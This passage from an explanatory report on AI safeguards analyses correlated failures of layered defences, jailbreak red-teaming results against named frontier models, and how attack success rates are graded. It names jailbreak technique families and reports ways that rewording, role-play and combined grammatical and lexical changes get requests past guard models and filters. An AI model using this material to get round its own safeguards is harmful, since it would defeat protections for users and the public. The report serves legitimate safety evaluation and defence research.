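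The safeguards around Vicuna did overlap in this way. If the layers had refused prompts independently of one another, at least one would have refused 81% of the 100 harmless test prompts. When Alotaibi and colleagues tested the layers one at a time, at least one refused 60%. The assembled stack refused 83%, including 23 prompts that every layer had let through on its own.

Interactions between the defences are a better explanation for this gap than for the gap in attack success, because here there was no search whose results could vary by chance. The added refusal prompt and the vote over altered copies both change what the model processes, and the probes then read the resulting activations. Together, these defences can cause refusals that none of them causes alone.

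The guard model alone let 3.0% of attacks succeed and wrongly refused 26% of the harmless prompts. Adding the other six layers lowered attack success to 2.3%, a difference that could be due to chance, and raised false refusals to 83%. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, from a benchmark for excessive refusal, the full stack refused all but two. On Llama-2, the full stack refused every harmless prompt in both sets, although that model refused half of the first set and 88% of the second without any safeguards.

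The middle probe blocked 26% of the harmless counterparts to the harmful requests, but only 1.8% of the general instructions that the team used to set the probe's threshold. Ordinary users would therefore meet far fewer refusals than the first figure suggests, though users with legitimate questions on sensitive topics may still be refused more often.

### Rules and model judges

The layers in that study mostly failed against an attacker who adapted to them. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested stronger layers in an easier setting, where no attacker adapted to them. The test set contained 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database, and 560 of them were labelled "block". One layer was a set of 174 rules that matched patterns in the text of an action, and the other four were general-purpose chat models that judged the same text.

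Two of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus, each missed 10.5% of the 560 dangerous actions. If their misses had been independent, both judges would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases. They did so in 5.2% of cases (29 actions), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43, as in the earlier example. Opus missed about half of the actions that Haiku missed.

The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either of those judges. But the rules and Opus together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Adding the rules to one judge helped much more than adding a second judge.

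Yang expresses such results as a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

P is the share of dangerous actions that the whole stack misses, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). The number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would together miss a share P is n = ln P / ln g. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and P is 0.052, so n is −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.3. For the rules and Opus, g is 0.119 and P is 0.0125, so n is −4.38 / −2.13, or about 2.1.

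| Pair | Miss rates | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 10.5%, 17.0% | 1.8% | 7.7% | 1.28 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10.5%, 17.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% | 1.21 |
| Rules and Haiku | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.94 |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 13.4%, 17.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2.13 |

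A value slightly above 2 means the layers missed the same action less often than they would if their misses were independent. Each of the last three rows has only seven to ten shared misses, so the excess over 2 could easily be chance.

The lowest possible value of n is 1 only if the layers have equal miss rates. Suppose one layer misses 50% of messages, including every message in the 5% that another layer misses. The first layer adds nothing, yet n is about 1.6 and ρ is only 0.23. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value of n beside each result. For the pairs in the table, this minimum is at most 1.12.

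Judges could also send an action to a human for review, which the table counts as catching it. If no human is available, a review is effectively a miss. With reviews counted as misses, pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, the rules combined with one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1, and all four judges together were worth only 1.65.

Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. Yang added a DeepSeek model and tested it with the other four on 431 of the dangerous actions. With reviews again counted as misses, the pairs that included it were equivalent to 1.26 to 1.34 layers, no better than two models from Anthropic.

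### How far the rule layer's result extends

The rules had some advantages in this test because Yang's project produced both the rules and the three collections of actions. It had tuned the rules on the first collection and patched them when the second exposed gaps. On the third collection, which covers cloud services and other areas the rules were not written for, they still missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions, so a layer can fail independently of other layers and still miss more than half of what it should catch.

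The rules and judges were also less independent in what they missed on 558 risky commands collected by another team. The rules missed 431 of the commands, and the judges missed 336 to 407. The overlap between the rules' misses and a judge's misses was about midway between independence and complete overlap, but still less than the overlap between two judges' misses.

Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges but does not claim that they are independent, even on the original data. A test with margins set in advance could not establish independence, partly because shared misses were so rare that the estimates were imprecise. An attacker who knew the rules could also write an action that matches none of them, leaving the judge as the only working layer.

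The cause of the correlation between judges is also uncertain. Yang estimated that 32% to 62% of it comes from some actions being hard for every judge, depending on how the analysis measured difficulty and counted reviews. The remainder may come from similar training, or from kinds of difficulty that the analysis did not capture. As Yang notes, Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that differences in difficulty are enough to make independently written programs fail on the same inputs.

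Yang also observes that the correlations between judges are similar to those in the earlier version of the paper by Alotaibi and colleagues. That similarity is weak evidence, because the revised version found a correlation of 0.62 with no safeguards present.

### When one message changes both grammar and wording

Neither study varied grammar and wording separately, so we can only infer what their results imply for a message that changes both. Such a message could make several layers fail together in two ways, depending on whether the layers rely on different cues or similar ones.

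Layers that rely on different cues can look ideal in tests with one change at a time. Suppose the library's word list and classifier each always catch the change that the other misses. If half of the test questions have only a grammatical change and half have only a change of wording, each layer misses 50%, but no question gets past both, and the correlation between their misses is −1, the best possible value. A question that combines the two changes still passes both filters. Real filters are less consistent, but a low or negative correlation on messages with one change still does not guarantee that the layers will catch messages that combine changes.

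This may be a particular risk for the combination that did best in Yang's test. If a change of wording gets a message past the pattern rules, a change of grammar only has to get it past the judge.

Layers that rely on similar cues could also fail together because unfamiliar language makes a message hard for all of them. In the earlier example, two layers both missed 0.1% of easy messages and 49% of hard ones. An attacker who can turn an easy message into a hard one therefore gains far more than you would expect from the average miss rates. If neither the refusal training nor the guard model's training covers a particular combination of changes, both layers may do badly on it.

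There is some evidence that several layers can miss the same message, though none of it concerns composed messages. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense experiment, both the refusals and the input filters of OpenAI's o1 models did worse, but the published rates do not show whether the same requests passed both. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that text in Telugu, written in another script, can pass both an input classifier and an output classifier because neither can parse it. They give this as a reason to distrust multiplying the layers' miss rates, but do not measure how often it happens.

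In the study of safeguards around Vicuna, the main search surrounded each request with other text, and only 3% of those attacks succeeded against the guard model. In a second search, another language model rewrote the request itself, and 19% got past the guard model, even though this search tried about one-thirtieth as many prompts. Alotaibi and colleagues report that the rewritten requests looked harmless to the guard model. The result suggests that rewording can weaken even the layer a stack mainly depends on. It does not show which features of the rewording mattered, or whether a second guard model would have missed the same prompts.

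Yang, however, found that two judges were less likely to both miss a dangerous action if it hid a command by encoding it or expressing it indirectly, as 65 of the actions did. Perhaps an obvious disguise makes a judge more likely to flag the action. But no pair of judges shared more than three misses among the disguised actions, and nobody had designed the disguises to defeat the judges. The result also may not apply to an ordinary question in the past tense, which is much less conspicuous than an encoded command.

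Testing these ideas would require the same four versions of each request as a test for interaction. Researchers would also have to record how the undefended model responds to each version and every layer's verdict on it, even if an earlier layer had already blocked it. They could then tell whether the composed version makes the layers' misses more correlated or only raises each layer's miss rate.

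### What a second layer still adds

Layering still helps when misses are correlated, but less than multiplying the layers' miss rates would predict. On any fixed set of messages, two layers that can only block messages never miss more together than the better one misses alone. The second layer helps whenever it catches something the first misses. If each layer has a miss rate of 10% and the correlation between their misses is 0.43, adding the second layer cuts the miss rate from 10% to 4.9%. Among Yang's judges, adding Opus to Haiku reduced the number of missed actions from 59 to 29.

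That guarantee does not extend to layers that change the prompt or the answer. Alotaibi and colleagues gave the same 100 adapted prompts to Llama-2 with no defence and to Llama-2 with the vote over altered copies. Of these prompts, 23 failed against the undefended model but succeeded against the defended one, and 12 did the opposite. The difference could be chance, but such a safeguard can in principle replace a refusal with a harmful answer.

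A layer's own miss rate is a poor guide to what it adds. Suppose the first layer misses 10% of messages. If a second layer also misses 10%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.43 with the first layer's, both layers miss 4.9% of messages. If the second layer instead misses 30%, but independently of the first, both miss only 3%. Dung and Mai therefore argue that research should often favour techniques with unusual failure modes over more reliable techniques that fail in the same circumstances as existing ones.

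In Yang's results, extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, with reviews counted as misses, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. By contrast, when Yang added the original rules to each of the four possible groups of three judges, they caught a total of 86 actions that the judges had missed, compared with 22 for a fourth judge. Some actions count more than once in these totals. When reviews counted as catches, the totals fell to 31 for the rules and 21 for a fourth judge.

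Developers choosing a second layer therefore need to test it on messages that their existing layers miss. If they are concerned about composed messages, the test has to include those, along with harmless requests that the new layer might wrongly refuse.

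## What red-teaming has found

A developer can test each layer of its safeguards separately, but outsiders usually have to test the whole stack at once, by sending it messages and judging the answers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the Berkeley nonprofit research group FAR.AI, tested the flagship models of four companies this way in June and July 2026. It used 1,500 attacks, each of which combined known techniques.

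### Attacks built from parts

The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and devised a few themselves. They adapted the public techniques instead of copying them, because developers tend to block the exact prompts that circulate. The table shows the four kinds of technique, with a harmless example of each from the library.

| Kind | Number | What it does | Library example |
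|---|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the request | Asks for a plot summary for the staff |
| Augmentation | 21 | Makes refusal less likely | Claims to be the head librarian |
| Change of form | 17 | Alters the text or turns it into another medium | Puts the question in French |
| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a fixed message after the first answer | Asks for more detail |

Each attack has one of 23 core strategies, any number of 21 augmentations, at most one of 17 changes of form and at most one of 6 follow-ups. If these could be combined freely, there would be 23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7 attacks, or about 6 billion. (The last two factors are 18 and 7 because they include the option of "none".) Many of these combinations make no sense, but the team counts over 100 million valid ones.

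There were too many possible attacks to run them all, so the researchers drew 1,000 at random and had an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about evenly. The red-teamer chose the other parts of each attack from experience of what tends to work, without tuning them to a particular model. All 1,500 attacks were static, because methods that revise an attack after each response would have cost too much to run on so many requests.

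### What counts as universal

The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half state a harmful aim openly. The other half are technical requests that the researchers considered harmful whatever the stated purpose. They tried to exclude requests that would become innocent if the user left out the motive, and had outside specialists check the technical half. The specialists agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps more with ordinary industrial knowledge.

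The models almost always refused these requests without a jailbreak. Over ten tries at each of the 360 requests, Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15.

To avoid running every attack on every request, the team screened the attacks first. An attack had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, and then on at least half of 24 others. The team ran the attacks that passed both screens on all 72 requests, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain if it succeeded on at least 75% of them (54 requests). The early screens probably rejected few effective attacks, since an attack with a true success rate of 75% would pass the first screen about 97% of the time.

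An attack can therefore count as "universal" here even if it works only for explosives, but working on 70% of the requests in every domain is not enough.

To count as a success, an answer had to comply with the request, stay on topic and contain enough of the harmful details on a checklist. When the researchers compared their automated graders with human labels on 600 responses, the graders counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The misses matter more because the bar for a universal jailbreak is high. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that succeeded 90% of the time would score only about 69% and would not count as universal. The published totals are therefore probably too low. The validation sample contained no confirmed jailbreaks of Claude or GPT models, so the graders' miss rate on those models is unknown.

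### Results for four models

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The same attacks gave very different results on models released within months of each other. Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. Newer versions were not always safer. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four domains, and random search found more universal jailbreaks on it overall than on Grok 4.3.

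Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. A likely reason is that Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, have put more work into that domain. Gemini's stack blocked at least 97% of the plain biology requests before the model began to answer, but none of the requests about explosives, cyberattacks or nuclear material. Grok's stack blocked more than 80% of the biology requests and few or none in most other domains.

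Defences other than early blocking can also work. Claude Fable 5's stack blocked every undisguised request in all five domains before the model answered. GPT-5.6 Sol's stack blocked at most 11% of undisguised requests about chemistry and explosives at that stage, yet the team found no universal jailbreak there either, so the model's refusals or some later layer must have stopped the attacks. The filters may do worse on disguised requests.

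A separate test by the security company F5 produced a similar order. In its *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026), Claude Fable 5 entered the ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. Such rankings go out of date quickly, and F5's more recent *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* lists the newer Grok 4.7 High in third place.

### What the prices mean

The $58 and $278 figures are averages. Each is the amount the team spent on random search against a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They exclude the cost of building FAR.AI's software and are not market prices.

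FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 as enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. This claim goes beyond the results, because the count behind the $58 includes any attack that was universal in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology.

Dividing spending by discoveries treats ten versions of one idea as ten discoveries. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak and tests candidates in random order. The attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests, then confirms any promising one on a total of 103. In simplified notation, the expected cost is

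cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R

Here c is the price of one attempt, s is the average chance that a candidate passes the quick screen, N is the number of candidates, and W is the number expected to pass both stages. The last factor, R, is at least 1 and rises when the successful candidates are near-duplicates. The modelled costs in the four domains other than biology are $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's cost is over $300 on this measure and under $300 on the other, but the order of the models is the same on both.

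When no attack succeeds, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so the team replaces W with 3. If the expected number of successes were above 3, the chance of finding none would be below 5%, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. Suppose the library tries 300 randomly composed questions on its chatbot and none reveals the ending. It can be 95% confident that no more than about 1 in 100 such questions works, so a reader who searched the same way should expect to try at least 100. If trying each question takes 8 messages at 2 cents each, the search would cost at least $16.

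FAR.AI's lower bound of about $14,200 rests on the same argument, but the exact figure is hard to interpret. It is the same for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, including Grok 4.5 in biology, even though the formula uses each model's own price per attempt. It also barely changes when the team varies the size of the quick screen, which should affect it substantially. The bound is safer to treat as a rough sign of difficulty than as the price of breaking any particular model.

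The bound also applies only to attackers who try combinations at random. If 1,000 random attempts find nothing, up to 0.3% of all combinations could still be universal jailbreaks, which would be 300,000 in a pool of 100 million.

### What expertise adds

Only 6.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The expert did this mainly by reusing a small set of effective techniques and leaving out those that add nothing or weaken an attack. Many of the 385 successful attacks on Grok are therefore likely to be similar, and a single fix might stop many of them.

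The expert's attacks also worked across more domains. Most of the universal jailbreaks from random search worked in one domain, while many more of the expert's worked in three or more. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, suggests that people are still better than automated search at recognising a pattern that will generalise (podcast interview notes, The Cognitive Revolution, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*).

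Random and expert attacks tended to succeed most often against the same combinations of model and domain. Across ten combinations, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. The researchers conclude that experts exploit the same weak points more effectively but do not uncover different ones. However, the experiment had little chance of showing otherwise, because the expert had to choose from the same 67 techniques and give each core strategy an equal share. An expert who was free to invent techniques might have found other weaknesses.

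Developers who test a model only with random attacks can greatly underestimate how often other attacks would succeed. About 98% of the random attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro fell short of the universal standard, so a developer who ran only those might have thought the model fairly secure.

### How much of the test concerns language

Only 17 of the 67 techniques, about a quarter, mainly change the form of a request. These include translation, look-alike characters, encodings and turning text into images. The methodology includes no change of tense, mood or voice. Most of the other 50 techniques change the context of the request, for example by giving the model a role to play or a document to complete. Some of these also change grammar and vocabulary, because a request that becomes part of a document no longer reads like a question.

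FAR.AI's attacks are compositions in a broad sense, but no attack used two of the 17 changes of form together, such as a translation and an altered spelling. The leaderboard therefore provides almost no evidence about messages that combine a grammatical change with lexical camouflage.

The team imposed this limit because a model often cannot understand a prompt with several changes. That is a good reason to leave out stacked encodings, but a weaker one for leaving out a past-tense question containing a euphemism, which a strong model should understand easily. The team itself cites Zhu and colleagues' finding that the newest models lose little of their ability when jailbroken.

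According to The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave was surprised that many of the most effective attack techniques resemble social engineering more than technical tricks. They include appeals to authority, role-play and pressure not to refuse, sometimes disguised to get past the input filters. He also says that almost none of the techniques work alone. This is plausible, but nobody can check it against the published results because the leaderboard's methodology gives no success rates for single techniques.

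FAR.AI does publish each technique's "marginal lift", which is the success rate of the random attacks that include the technique minus the rate of those that do not. Some techniques had a positive lift across models and domains, while others helped in some and hurt in others. Marginal lift averages over whatever else the attacks contained, so it can't show whether two techniques reinforce each other. The raw data might show this, because the random attacks include or omit each technique independently, as the interaction model requires. However, most pairs of techniques may occur too rarely to give a clear answer.

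### Adaptive tests of the same models

Testers who can revise their attacks have had more success. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI had the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) test the model's safeguards. According to Penligent, a security vendor that summarised the system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks in which the model used tools, and did not seem to make it less capable. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

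Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) also report, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. They do not say who found it, so this may be one of AISI's results rather than an independent confirmation.

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol a few days after launch and found no universal jailbreaks. This is compatible with AISI's result, mainly because FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance. When one failed, the team moved on to the next, whereas an adaptive tester can use the failure to work out which layer blocked the message and what to change. FAR.AI also tested only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of its techniques, and AISI may have used techniques that FAR.AI didn't include.

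Timing could also matter, since OpenAI had fixed the reported jailbreaks before FAR.AI began testing. The tasks differed too, as FAR.AI sent single messages, sometimes with one scripted follow-up, and judged the text of the answers, while AISI tested long sequences of actions.

GPT-5.5 has also been tested with both adaptive and static attacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. FAR.AI later ran its 1,500 static attacks on the same model and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI had updated the safeguards several times in between, so the difference in results could be due to the updates, the testing method or both.

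OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an adaptive, automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Even at an assumed price of one dollar an hour, that is about 50 times FAR.AI's $14,000 bound. In a test where attackers could probe and escalate over a conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards did about as well as GPT-5.5. If the new product is harder to jailbreak, most of the improvement probably comes from the layers around the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes a revised release of Sol and the smaller Luna with the same safeguards.

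OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity because serious attacks take dozens or hundreds of turns. It argues that if every turn needed its own jailbreak, the effort required would grow exponentially. This argument relies on layers of defence that make retrying difficult, such as account bans. If each turn succeeds 90% of the time, an attacker who has to start again after any refusal has only a 0.5% chance of completing 50 turns in a row. One who can retry the refused turn needs about 56 attempts on average to complete all 50.

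Narrow jailbreaks can also have serious consequences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak for a narrow set of cyber tasks. FAR.AI's test was not designed to detect such a jailbreak, since an attack that works on only a few requests never reaches the 75% bar.

Estimates of how long an expert needs to break the strongest models vary widely. Gleave estimates weeks for models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while AISI reportedly needed hours in some cases. These figures may cover different versions of the safeguards and different kinds of harm. Both measure skilled labour, which FAR.AI's dollar figures leave out.

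The public record of jailbreaks is probably incomplete. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers who report certain jailbreaks, but that the main programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks forbid participants to publish without permission, even after the developer fixes the flaw. Several other companies exclude jailbreaks from their reporting schemes. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Both writers have an interest in the subject, because they want better reporting channels and Gleave's organisation tests unreleased models for many developers. If they are right about the confidentiality terms, the lack of a published jailbreak for a model is weak evidence that nobody has found one.

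### What human testers try

FAR.AI's researchers chose which techniques to combine. *Guarding the Guardrails*, by Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, describes a challenge at Sapienza University of Rome that left this choice to less experienced people. In it, 48 master's students had two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. Their nine tasks ranged from obtaining dangerous information to making the model reveal a secret word. The students produced 1,364 dialogues, mostly in Italian and with about three messages each, and 185 of the dialogues (13.6%) succeeded.

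The researchers labelled the techniques in each dialogue and grouped them into seven families. A dialogue could belong to several.

| Family | Dialogues | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Roles and fictional scenarios | 696 | 15.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 11.9% |
| Overload and distraction | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 14.4% |
| Misleading earlier context | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 9.4% |
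| Claims of special privileges | 100 | 11.0% |
| No technique | 110 | 6.4% |

Changes of grammar and wording belong to the obfuscation family, along with misspelling, encoding and rare languages. The students used this family in only about a tenth of the dialogues, and it had the lowest success rate of the seven families. It did slightly better than using no technique, but with 13 successes in one group and 7 in the other, the difference could easily be due to chance.

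This is weak evidence that linguistic changes are ineffective in general. Minerva-7B may have been too small to interpret some of the disguised requests correctly. The family also mixes paraphrases with ciphers, and the students may have saved obfuscation for the harder tasks. Difficulty varied a lot between tasks. One task, which required students to get round an arbitrary rule, had a 48% success rate, high enough to skew the overall results.

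Most dialogues combined techniques. Based on the family counts, dialogues that used any of the seven families averaged about 1.9 each, and the successful ones averaged about the same. Students who mixed more families therefore do not seem to have succeeded more often, although this rough count ignores combinations of techniques within a family.

The most effective pair of techniques succeeded in 6 of 20 dialogues, or 30%. One technique in that pair succeeded 31% of the time across all the combinations that included it, so adding the other brought no visible benefit. The students also chose their own combinations, and may have tried more elaborate ones after simple ones failed. The challenge is a good record of which combinations people use, but it can't be used to measure how much combining techniques helped.

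Giarrusso and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5 could recognise 91 of the successful attacks from the users' messages. It recognised 65.9% without help and 78.0% when given the list of technique families. Every dialogue in this test was an attack, so the test did not measure how often the list would make GPT-5 suspect an innocent user.

### A standard set of attacks

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) provides a fixed test that developers can use to compare models over time. It covers single messages in plain text. MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, also maintains AILuminate, the benchmark whose prompts researchers turned into verse and scholarly prose. The new test applies 12 known attacks to 264 harmful prompts, 24 in each of 11 categories. The results cover only 11 of the attacks because the graders could not assess the twelfth properly.

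The benchmark's main measure, the "resilience gap", is the rate of safe answers to plain prompts minus the rate under attack. Across eight open-weight models, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

The models behind that average differed widely. The three smaller ones, with at most 31 billion parameters, had a mean gap of about 21 points. If the average counts all eight models equally, the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers to the altered prompts than to the plain ones. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may be robust, may have misunderstood the altered prompts, or may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. Errors by the graders, which tended to label safe answers as unsafe, could also have affected the result.

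The most effective attacks used role-play or ready-made templates, or wrapped the request in another structure. Framing also generally worked better than changes to the text itself in FAR.AI's results and the Italian challenge. The three tests used different models and goals, so their agreement is more informative than any single ranking. But none of them tested grammatical changes as a separate category, and the past-tense experiments show that such changes can be very effective on some models.

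The small average gap may understate the risk. Verse raised attack success by 35 points on prompts from the same family of benchmarks. The studies used different models, prompts and graders, so their figures are not directly comparable, but developers have had more time to train their models against well-known attacks than against unfamiliar styles. MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret to stop developers from training on them, but the techniques behind them are public.

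The benchmark reports its results by model, category of harm and type of attack, and does not compare single attacks with combinations. A model could therefore do well on every attack in the benchmark and still fail when someone uses two of them in one message.

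## How test results are graded and severity is rated

A published attack success rate depends on which requests the testers send, how many tries they allow, how they grade the answers, and how harmful an answer has to be to count. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates are comparable if they estimate the same kind of quantity and measure it accurately. Many published comparisons fail to meet one of these conditions. Some compare different quantities, like a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

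*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes a mainly qualitative argument and notes that it does not itself identify which gaps in the evidence more data would close. Larger samples reduce chance variation, but they don't correct a badly chosen set of requests or a grader that keeps making the same mistake.

### The requests and the number of tries

Some test sets contain requests that a model has no reason to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, one of which asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Models complied with 31% to 52% of the plain versions. The team judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts about political activities, clearly would not for two, and was borderline for the other seven. A success rate of over 80% in that category is therefore weak evidence about safety.

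The number of tries can matter even more. In one comparison the team examined, a new jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% on a Llama 2 model, against 31% for an established one. But the new method had 392 answers to choose from for each request, while the established one had a single answer from the end of its search. The table shows how much extra tries can raise the success rate if every try has the same independent chance of succeeding.

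| Chance per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 3% | 26% | 78% | Over 99.9% |

Repeating a plain request can work without a jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 plain prompts to Llama 2 7B 50 times, using a setting that makes answers more random, 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88% with about 50 tries, though with a different grader. The 83% is partly due to harmless prompts in the set, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. The result still shows that a jailbreak given many tries needs to be compared with a plain request given the same number.

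A single-try success rate can't be converted into a rate for many tries, because the latter also depends on how success is spread across requests. For example, a model that always answers the same 20 out of 100 harmful requests and never the rest has a 20% rate after both one try and 50, while a model with a 20% chance of answering each request on every try goes from 20% to almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this effect. More random settings barely changed the single-try rate, except at the extreme, but greatly raised the rate over 49 tries because more requests had at least a small chance of success.

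Differences in the number of tries limit how far the earlier results on language can be compared. The past-tense experiment allowed up to 20 rewordings of each request, the tests of other grammatical forms allowed ten tries, and the test of scholarly and literary prose sent each item once. Unequal tries could also make combining changes look more effective than it is. If a single change succeeds 5% of the time and a tester tries ten versions that combine changes, each with the same 5% success rate, at least one will succeed about 40% of the time.

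The success rate also depends on whether messages or people are counted. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI safety company, covers a red-teaming challenge from November 2026 in which 2.8% of 5.7 million messages broke a model's safeguards. Of the 4,508 people who took part, 1,179 (26%) succeeded at least once. Those people averaged 133 successes each, so the per-message rate doesn't describe the typical tester or the most skilled ones.

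Two of the tracker's benchmarks allow different numbers of attempts. For biological misuse, it gives the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards, which is 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra. For prompt injection, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the success rate within 15 attempts, which is 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a 2.9% chance per attempt would become about 36% over 15 independent attempts. The appropriate number of attempts depends on the attacker, since someone who risks losing an account after a few refusals has fewer than someone who can keep opening new accounts.

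### The threshold for a success

Many graders score each answer, and the tester chooses the score at which an answer counts as a success. The library chatbot's vague answer about "someone close to the house", which scored 0.5, would count as a success at a threshold of 0.4 and a failure at 0.6. In the past-tense experiment, a stricter grader lowered the measured success rate on GPT-4o from 88% to 65%.

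A threshold can also apply to a whole attack. An attack that works on half the requests in a domain falls below FAR.AI's bar for a universal jailbreak, so it is not counted in the published total. The nonprofit's announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model Safeguards* (2026), says in a subheading that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once". That is true only of universal jailbreaks, since GPT-5.6 Sol answered an undisguised harmful request.

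### What graders get wrong

Most large tests use a language model as the grader, because people can't read thousands of answers quickly. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the grader catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

observed rate = tα + f(1 − α)

A comparison between two models can be unfair even if the grader is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models have a true success rate of 50% and the grader is right about each model's answers 80% of the time, but the observed rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the grader catches 76% of the first model's successes and wrongly counts 16% of its failures as successes, compared with 90% and 30% for the second model.

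If testers know both error rates, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

α = (observed rate − f) / (t − f)

This gives 50% for both models in the example. But testers have to measure t and f separately for each model and each kind of attack, and Chouldechova and colleagues say testers rarely do this. Errors do vary in practice. Two graders often mistook Claude 2.1's safe answers for harmful ones because it gave them in an unusual way, and language models tend to favour their own output.

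False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If 1% of attacks on a model truly succeed, and the grader catches 90% of successes but wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes, the observed success rate is about 2.9%, and roughly two thirds of the recorded successes are false. Developers who report rates this low need to publish the grader's error rates as well.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested how consistently the grader scored answers in the experiment with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B. They compared 6,474 pairs of identical calls to the grader, at the setting meant to make its output repeatable. The scores differed in 17.6% of pairs, and the verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded differed in 4.7%. To reduce this noise, they graded each distinct answer five times and took the majority verdict.

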